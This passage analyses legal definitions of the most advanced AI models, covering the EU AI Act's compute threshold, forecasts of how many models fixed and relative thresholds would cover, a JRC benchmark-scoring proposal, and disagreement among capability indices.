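By early 2026 the compute threshold no longer matched the Act's definition, since the largest training runs were probably using more than ten times as much compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, an April article for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) called the threshold outdated and reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi saw this as a test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and still be predictable.

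In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026. A review does not have to change the threshold, so the note is consistent with what Bertuzzi reported two months later.

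The threshold had not changed by July 27, 2026, the date of the consolidated text that the European Commission displays. That text marks recent amendments, none of them to Article 51. No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold that autumn.

That summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of the Act's provisions and postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It left Article 3(64), Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged.

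The definition changes as soon as someone releases a better model, but a new threshold normally takes months to take effect. The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a procedure the Omnibus restated. After the Commission adopts an act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission sent them a new threshold on December 1, 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June with an extension. It could take effect sooner only if both institutions said they would not object.

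An outdated threshold does not change which models belong in the category in principle, but it changes who has to prove something. When the leading models were trained with about 10²⁵ operations, a model that passed the threshold probably did match them, and a false presumption could be the exception, as Article 52(2) assumes. With the leaders at ten or twenty times that amount, a model just over the threshold probably trails them. Its provider still has to notify the Commission, assemble evidence and meet a demanding standard to show this, even though it is already likely from the compute figures. A provider that doesn't contest the presumption accepts the duties. In practice, then, the Act works much more like a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations that providers can contest than like the relative definition in Article 3(64).

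That helps a regulator worried about dangerous models behind the frontier, because the presumption covers them without the Commission having to show anything. The benefit is accidental, though, and any provider could remove its model from the category by rebutting the presumption.

### Enforcement since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

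The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on August 29, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as concerning safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set concerned whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, so no public enforcement case has yet involved the comparison with the most advanced models.

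On October 11, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies and that its requests did not amount to a finding of wrongdoing. Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep pace with the technology, pointing to the scientific panel's advice and to rules that cover a model's whole life. A few days earlier, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, had noted criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

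Providers have longer to comply for some older models. Those that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet their obligations for it, according to the European Commission. By then, any such model that was at the frontier when it came out will be at least two years old.

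## What is gained when the line moves by itself?

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has not moved since 2023, but the models on either side of it have changed. Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated this way. More models pass it as developers use more compute, while models as capable as those the drafters had in mind fall below it as training becomes more efficient. A relative definition is meant to keep up with these changes without anyone amending the law.

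Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) measures the first effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, estimates that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold each year. The first model it recorded above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. In its median projection, about 30 models pass that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The pace is uncertain, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80 models for 2027, but the count accelerates in all three scenarios. The count has already grown large at the much lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Epoch AI once counted 81 models above it, plus 86 more that might qualify, and by May 2025 there were at least 324.

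The second effect is harder to measure. According to Epoch AI, estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.8 to 5.3 times. Suppose a developer trains a model this year with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's threshold. Two years later, a rival could build an equally capable model with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the slow rate, or 7 × 10²⁴ at the fast one. California's law would not cover the rival's model in either case, and at the fast rate the EU's compute presumption would not apply to it either.

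Developers can also derive a small model from a large one, as Maldonado (2026) points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. In distillation, for example, a developer trains the small model on the large one's outputs. The small model picks up much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the compute.

These two errors don't cancel out. A developer whose model is unremarkable by current standards has to write risk frameworks and pay for audits, which Maldonado calls a compliance tax, while a more efficient developer with a riskier model may have no obligations.

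### Counting the covered models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover up to 2028. They based the forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. They left out 2024 because its records were still incomplete.

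They started with the total compute used for AI and worked down to individual models. One source suggested that this total was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and another suggested 6.3. They used about 4.1, which gives the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they acknowledge is subjective. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

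They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and about 9% to models trained with between a hundredth and a tenth as much. They randomly drew models for each size band until they had used up its compute. They ran the procedure 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a range of outcomes.

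| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, new that year | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3–17 |
| Within one order, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |
| Within one and a half orders, new that year | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 11–55 |

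The yearly figures are medians. Part of the gap between 165 and 15 arises because Kumar and Manning's totals for fixed thresholds accumulate from year to year, while their totals for relative thresholds include only models released that year. Subtracting each fixed-threshold total from the next year's makes the two roughly comparable. The number of new models above 10²⁵ would then rise from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028, while the number within one order of magnitude of the largest run would stay between 14 and 16. This gap is smaller than the one between 165 and 15, but a regulator with a fixed threshold would still have more than twice as many new models to cover in 2028 as in 2025.

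The forecast for the fixed threshold is probably too low. Epoch's database misses many models far behind the frontier, and by 2028 a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will be far behind it. To allow for this, Kumar and Manning assigned more compute to smaller models, and their median forecast for the 10²⁵ threshold rose to as high as 359 models.

We do not have much evidence yet on how accurate the forecast is. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning expected 45 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 32 to 64, so the list is compatible with their forecast. For 10²⁶, their median of 24 models by the end of 2026 is close to Epoch's projection of about 30, but the two projections are not independent because they rely on the same database.

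### Why the relative count stays flat

Let T be all the compute used to train released models in a year, and s the share of it that goes to the largest one. The largest model then uses sT operations, and the models within one order of magnitude of it use between sT/10 and sT. A typical model in this band uses sT/√10, the geometric mean of the two ends. In a simplified case that Kumar and Manning work through, the band receives 90% of all training compute, so the number of models in it is roughly:

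0.9T ÷ (sT/√10) ≈ 2.8/s

The total, T, cancels out, so if developers use ten times as much compute, the band holds the same number of models, each trained with ten times as much. Under a fixed threshold, the same growth puts more models above the threshold.

The count still depends on s, the largest run's share of all training compute. If s is half, the band has room for only five or six models, but if it is 5%, there is room for 56. Kumar and Manning drew s from the same distribution for every year from 2025 to 2028, so their median count was almost bound to stay flat. They expect more developers to reach the largest scales, but they allowed for this by favouring lower values of s in all four years instead of making s fall over time.

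In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest training run grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030. In its other scenarios, the figure is 3 or 56. Kumar and Manning found that the historical count also varied, with 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A relative threshold stops the count from rising just because everyone uses more compute, but the count can still rise if more companies catch up with the leader.

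All these figures use compute as a stand-in for capability. A threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run keeps too many models from exceeding it, but it makes the efficiency problem worse because the threshold rises every year while the compute needed for a given capability falls.

The largest model may not be the most capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but that it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A compute threshold based on Grok 4 could therefore exclude models that perform just as well. A definition that compares capabilities, such as the EU's Article 3(64), avoids this in principle. But the stable count of 14 to 16 models may not hold under such a definition, because the number covered depends on how close models are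 to each other in capability.

### Amending the number by hand

A legislature could keep a fixed threshold and ask an agency to update it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Heim and Koessler likewise thought the EU would have to update its threshold as the frontier moved if it meant to cover frontier models, but neither threshold has risen so far.

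American export controls on supercomputers show how hard it can be to keep a fixed threshold up to date. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, commercial computers improved so quickly that this definition was soon obsolete. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

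A relative definition would have solved only the first of these problems. If the controls had covered any computer within a factor of ten of the fastest, officials would not have had to keep revising the number, but they would still have been comparing computers in an obsolete unit. Training compute could also become an obsolete measure. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, so much of their compute, as Maldonado notes, goes into answering questions instead of training.

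Updating a number by regulation is also slow. A U.S. agency normally has to publish a proposed change, let the public comment, respond to the comments and publish a final rule. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that this takes from several months to several years, and the rule generally can't take effect for another 30 to 60 days. For economically significant rules, a White House review typically adds several months.

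Suppose the whole process takes 18 months. At a growth rate of 4.6 times a year, the largest training run becomes about ten times larger in that time. A threshold that was a tenth of the frontier when the agency proposed it would be about a hundredth of the frontier by the time it took effect.

Agencies can move faster when they have "good cause" to skip steps. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule prohibiting sales of certain AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule. But comments can improve a rule and make the agency more accountable. With a relative definition, the public would comment on the formula at the start and might have no say over the numbers it later produces.

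Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, write the definition. The Center would consult the private sector, develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier AI laws address, and set up a process for updating it regularly. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the current numerical thresholds and worries that legal definitions will diverge further. A federal definition would prevent that only if the states adopted it or Congress overrode theirs.

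Maldonado cites the EU's definition as a precedent, but that definition changes whenever a better model appears, while hers would change when the Center revised it. That would spare developers some sudden changes but bring back the risk of delay.

Her proposal also has two aims that could conflict. She wants the category to stay small, and she wants it to cover the models whose capabilities create exceptional risks. If 300 models had those capabilities, the Center would have to give up one aim.

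### A steady workload, whatever the danger

A regulator that can expect about 15 new regulated models a year can plan how many evaluators to hire, and the developers of all other models avoid the cost of compliance. But the calculation doesn't measure danger. Kumar and Manning recognise this, and say the case for a relative threshold depends partly on whether a model's risks come from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier.

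Suppose that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could help a novice make a biological weapon. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 such models would exist by the end of 2028. A threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run would cover about 15 of that year's releases, and it would cover the same number if none of the 81 were dangerous. If all 81 were dangerous, the rising count under a fixed 10²⁶ threshold would reflect a growing problem, and the law should cover more models.

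Governments can also respond to a rising count without moving the threshold. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could expand their capacity to regulate and lighten the duties for less risky models.

### Somebody still has to measure

A relative definition means no one has to amend the threshold, but someone still has to work it out. Kumar and Manning sketch a procedure in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during that period that is larger, or within one order of magnitude, has additional reporting or transparency duties. A developer that would need to know only its own compute under a fixed threshold now also needs to know the leader's, which the leader may not have published.

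Epoch AI's list shows how difficult this is for an outsider. The largest run on the list is Grok 3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵. Of the 33 models, six have estimates above the threshold, 19 have estimates below it, and eight have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both among the leading models of mid-2025. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put several models on the wrong side of the threshold.

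Unlike Epoch, a regulator can require developers to report their compute, but it would also need a way to check the reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules provide no independent technical way to verify that the reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant training runs. Measuring capability is also difficult because the result depends on which tests the regulator chooses.

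Someone also has to choose the margin in a relative definition. Epoch AI's database classes a model as "frontier" if it ranked near the top by training compute when it was released. New releases change which models qualify without any decision by Epoch, but Epoch still has to choose the cut-off, which is the top five on one of its pages and the top ten in the database's documentation.

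## How can a regulator turn "most advanced" into a test?

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to judge high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but it specifies no benchmark or passing score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to supply them. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. It is not a Commission position, and they took no view on whether it suits the legal classification under Article 51.

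They would run a few well-known tests on each model, combine the results into one score, and compare it with the score of a reference model. Any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. In the invented case of Hazel, the company could not tell whether Birch, at 142, was one of "the most advanced" models. If the Commission had named Birch as the reference, the company would have known that Hazel had to score below 142 to escape the extra duties.

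### Combining several tests into one score

Hobbhahn and colleagues looked for tests that researchers already use widely and that cover general abilities. A test should cost no more than about $1,000 to run, or three days of one skilled person's time. It should also not be saturated, which they define as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. They proposed six tests but used only the first four in their trial:

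- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, with ten options each;
- GPQA Diamond, 198 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each;
- MATH level 5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks;
- 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests a model as a coding agent, working through a problem with software tools;
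- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering.

They combined the results using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for replacing several related measurements with fewer. With just two tests, the results could be plotted on a chart with one dot per model, showing its MMLU-Pro score along the bottom and its GPQA score up the side. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a long cloud running from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the direction in which that cloud is longest. A model's position along it is a single number that keeps as much as possible of the difference between models. The calculation is the same for four tests, though the chart would need four dimensions.

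The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the test scores of many models, strong and weak, in a table.
2. Standardise the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would dominate the result.
3. Compute the first principal component, which assigns each test a weight.
4. Multiply each of a model's standardised scores by the weight for that test, and add up the results.
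5. Compare the total with that of the reference model.

In symbols, if a model scores xᵢ on test i, and that test has average mᵢ, spread sᵢ and weight wᵢ, then:

Score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) ÷ sᵢ

Once the table is complete, the averages, spreads and weights stay the same for every model. The formula therefore simplifies to one that a developer can apply with a pocket calculator. With the trial data, and with each test result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is:

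Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A model with average results on all four tests scores zero, so a negative score only means below average. GPQA has the largest multiplier because models' scores vary least on it, so each percentage point is stronger evidence of where a model stands. Before the conversion back to raw scores, the four tests contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

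Here is the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral:

| | Multiplier | GPT-4o result | Contribution | Mistral Large result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
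| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | | **0.93** |

With unrounded multipliers, the authors get 0.993 and 0.942.

Because the weights are so even, the paper also suggests a simpler version that is little more than an average of the test results. On its data, a plain average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the full method. The statistics therefore matter less for ranking the models than for showing that the tests have enough in common to justify a single score.

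### The trial on 33 models

The authors ran the four tests on 33 models available in early 2025, using GPT-4o as the reference. They describe the trial as a proof of concept with many known failures. The ten highest scores were:

| Model | Score | Passes if GPT-4o is the reference | Passes if o1-preview is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | yes | yes |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | yes | yes |
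| o1-mini | 2.53 | yes | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | yes | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | yes | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | yes | no |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | yes | no |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | no | no |

Nine models pass the test when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two pass when o1-preview is. Both are OpenAI models, and in early 2025 someone could reasonably have named either as one of the most advanced models.

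Mistral Large misses the GPT-4o line by 0.051. Each question on GPQA Diamond is worth 3.27 ÷ 198, or about 0.0165, so three more correct answers would have left Mistral Large just short, and four would have been enough to pass. Its result corresponds to 83 correct answers and GPT-4o's to 87. Because of this small difference, only one of the two developers would have the Act's extra duties.

A margin of three or four questions is also too small to show that one model is better. If we treat the 198 questions as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 42% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. Some of that error cancels out in a comparison because both models answer the same questions, but the margin is still very small.

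The Act requires a model's capabilities to "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify how to treat a mixed result. Mistral Large, for example, beat GPT-4o by eight percentage points in mathematics and lost on the other three tests. A weighted score lets strength on one test make up for weakness on another. If a model had to at least equal GPT-4o on all four tests, only five models would pass, including GPT-4o itself. If one test were enough, 16 would pass. The scoring rule affects the number of covered models about as much as the choice of reference does.

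Some models don't fit on the scale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a leading model for designing proteins, because of its biological capabilities. ESM3 used about 10²⁴ operations in training, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Exam questions and programming tasks would not measure its skill with proteins. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that coding tests would not help to assess biological capabilities.

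### When the test itself fails

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of the 33 models, although DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. According to the paper, R1 constantly ran out of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, before it submitted an answer. It scored 7% on GPQA Diamond, where *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) puts random guessing at 25%.

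The authors warn that their data may contain other such cases, and QwQ-32B-Preview looks like one. It solved 80% of the HumanEval tasks but scored less than 3% on both multiple-choice tests. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores slightly higher than o1-preview on MATH level 5, which is hard to believe. The authors filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, and this may be one of them.

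In a real assessment, a failure like R1's would usually help the developer, because a lower score could exempt a capable model from the rules. The proposed test instructions specify how to prompt the model, how much randomness to allow in its answers, and how many runs to average, but not how long an answer may be, which was the setting that mattered for R1.

If developers ran the tests themselves, the regulator would need to know about such settings. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them, including what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. That might expose a bad setting, but to compare models the regulator would also have to standardise the settings.

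### Sparing weak models most of the tests

Agent tests are expensive, and most models have no chance of matching the leaders. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose three rounds of testing, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

1. Every model takes MMLU-Pro. One that scores below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer can stop there.
2. The remaining models take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
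3. The models still left take the other tests, and the authority or the developer computes the overall score.

In the trial data, 19 of the 33 models would stop after the first round. Three more would stop after the second if failing either test is enough, though the paper's wording could also mean that a model has to fail both. The remaining 11 would go on to the third round, the costly agent tests. They include all nine models that pass with GPT-4o as the reference, so the screening would have cut the number of models needing these tests by two-thirds without changing the outcome.

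The minimum scores would have to rise along with the reference. With o1-preview as the reference, keeping the same percentages would put 11 models through every test to find two. Screening also makes a faulty test result more serious. DeepSeek-R1 got 50% on MMLU-Pro and would have been eliminated in the first round, before its results on the other tests could show that something was wrong.

### How much can one number capture?

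The method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the results. Within a model family, this component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests, using only data from weaker models. This is good evidence that the first component reflects a broad ability that extends to tasks outside the benchmarks.

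In the JRC trial, the first component accounts for 69% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. Each component would account for about 25% if the four tests were unrelated, so the tests have a lot in common. But the score leaves out nearly a third of the variation, including differences in what models are good at, such as Mistral Large's strength in mathematics, and errors like R1's.

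The share is lower still in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which applied the same analysis to the data behind Epoch's own capability index and found that the first component captured about half of the variance. Every test had a positive weight, so models that did well on one test again tended to do well on the others.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the tests to be as diverse as possible, so that the score reflects general capability rather than, say, mathematics alone. But the more the tests differ, the less of the variation a single number can capture. Their trial left out the two agent tests, which differ most from the others, so the full set of six might well have given a figure below 69%.

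Researchers also disagree about how many underlying abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too few of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different. Hobbhahn and colleagues list the instability of these results as a limitation of their method.

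*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a separate proposal for the AI Act, depends less on which models and tests are available. It assesses models in four cognitive domains, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, by the level of ability that tasks demand in each. The framework is meant to determine whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it is among the most advanced, but a regulator could adapt it to compare models domain by domain.

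### Does the ranking hold up?

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much their ranking changed when they altered the data. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of models in two rankings. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order, and 0 if as many pairs switch order as keep it.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points in every result | 0.966 |
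| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.818 |
| One test removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two tests removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 20 random models removed before computing the weights (average) | 0.978 |
| 30 random models removed (average) | 0.813 |

The paper lists both 0.7208 and 0.8182 for noise of 10 points. With 33 models, only 0.8182 corresponds to a whole number of switched pairs, so it is presumably the correct figure.

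The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they also call these checks preliminary. The overall ranking is stable. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.966 means that only nine pairs switched order. But most pairs, such as o3-mini and Llama 2, are so easy to rank that no plausible error would reverse them. A regulator needs the right order for the few models near the line, where small errors can change it. With the multipliers held constant, noise of just 2.5 points in the results of both GPT-4o and Mistral Large would put Mistral Large ahead about two times in five.

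A regulator could deal with this by treating scores close to the line as inconclusive and requiring more tests, or by drawing the line where no model scores nearby. In the trial, the widest gap among the top ten is between Gemini 1.5 Flash at 1.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.78. A line in the middle of that gap would cover six models, and small scoring errors would be much less likely to change which ones. But there may not be a gap where the regulator needs one.

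### Moving the line every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months. The authority would replace saturated tests, revise the instructions for running the tests, and reset the threshold so that it falls between the least capable model it considers "most advanced" and the most capable model it does not. As the threshold rises, some models would lose their high-impact status.

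This rule requires the authority to know which models belong to the leading group before it draws the line. The scores rank the candidates but do not show where the group ends. In the trial data, the group could plausibly end after two, six or nine models. Once the authority has decided, the method applies its decision consistently to models it has not yet considered.

The paper leaves the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds. It calls its own choice of GPT-4o for February 2025 arbitrary, and says that by July, five months later, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Neither was in the trial, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, was. On the trial data, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview removes seven of the nine covered models. The actual list in July would have been longer than the remaining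 two, because new models had come out by then.

The threshold would stay the same between updates even if a much better model appeared, so in practice the method produces a series of fixed thresholds, each lasting six months. This would give developers a definite score to compare with their own, but the updates might be hard to keep on schedule. If each one needed a delegated act, the three-month objection period would take up half of every cycle.

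An update would also change the scale. Each score depends on the average and spread of the results in the table, so adding stronger models lowers the score of every model already there, even though their test results are the same. New tests would also change the weights. The authority would therefore have to recalculate the reference model's score after each update, and nobody could directly compare scores from different editions.

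### What the Commission has done since

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the method or named a reference model. But in June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel that works on model classification and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel resembles the expert group that Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted to oversee the choice of tests. It held its second regular meeting on November 23.

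If the panel takes up the proposal, it will need to replace much of the 2025 test set. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval no longer distinguished between the leading models. In July 2026 the AI Office published a report from a forum of more than 100 experts, who found that frontier models were approaching the limits of what current tests can measure. Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026) summarises the report. When all the leading models score close to the maximum, a test can still identify weak models but cannot show which of the strong ones is ahead.

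The AI Office has commissioned a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop standard evaluations of cyber capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities and carrying out attacks, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. A regulator could use these tests to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities are dangerous without first establishing which model is the most advanced.

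## Why is it hard to say which model leads?

In September 2026 the strongest candidates for the most advanced AI model were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index by 167 to 165. The two models tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 65.0% when both could use software tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A regulator who had to name the leader would have got a different answer from each measure. The method proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues would not have helped, because the regulator has to choose the reference model before applying it.

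### What each index averages

Epoch's index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average would favour a model that had taken only easy ones. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) set out this approach, which places models and tests on one scale. In the version in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is:

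Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, so a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope, a, measures how sharply the test separates models near that level. Epoch estimates all these values together from the published results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Under the formula, a two-point lead can produce only a small difference in test scores. With Epoch's values for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the formula predicts about 85% for Astra and 83% for Fable. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it predicts 98.9% and 98.4%. The gap would be about ten percentage points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope whose difficulty matched the models' level.

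Artificial Analysis instead takes a weighted average of a fixed set of tests. In September, agent tasks and general tests each had 30% of the weight, and coding and scientific reasoning each had 20%. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a fifth edition, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. These weights reflect a judgement about which kinds of work matter, and another reasonable tester could choose different ones.

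Changes to the set of tests also affected how Astra ranked against Fable. OpenAI's launch table used edition 4.1.1 of the index, where Astra scored 61.2, below Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Anthropic models. On September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced edition 4.2, which dropped a saturated test and gave more weight to questions that developers cannot see in advance. Fable still led. Within days edition 4.3 replaced two tests that carried 15% of the weight. Astra led on both new tests, and on September 9 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a tie between the two models. If a law had used this index with Fable as the reference model and a "match or exceed" rule, Astra would have been outside the regulated class on September 4 and inside it on September 9.

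Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, and it had earlier held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. The ranking was sensitive because neither model was better at everything. In a comparison of nine tests, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* had Astra ahead on five and Fable on four. Two of the tests are enough to show the effect of weighting:

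| | AutomationBench (office workflows) | Humanity's Last Exam | Average, 50:50 | Average, 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 57.2% | 49.3 | 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 65.0% | 48.2 | 51.6 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from one test to the other changes the leader. A model leads regardless of the weights only if it does at least as well as its rivals on every test.

It may therefore be better to refer to leading models in the plural, as the EU's Act does. The group could include every model that no other model beats on every test. But when there are many tests, a model can qualify by doing well on just one. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest composite score of the six models in OpenAI's table, but on the coding test DeepSWE it scored within 0.3 points of Astra, which came first, and more than six points above Fable.

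A single test can also have two leaders if it is scored in two ways. AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports two results for each model. Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the marking criteria, against 61.2% for another model in the table. But the other model had the higher Elo rating, 1800 against 1785, because that rating also includes head-to-head comparisons of the quality of analysis and presentation.

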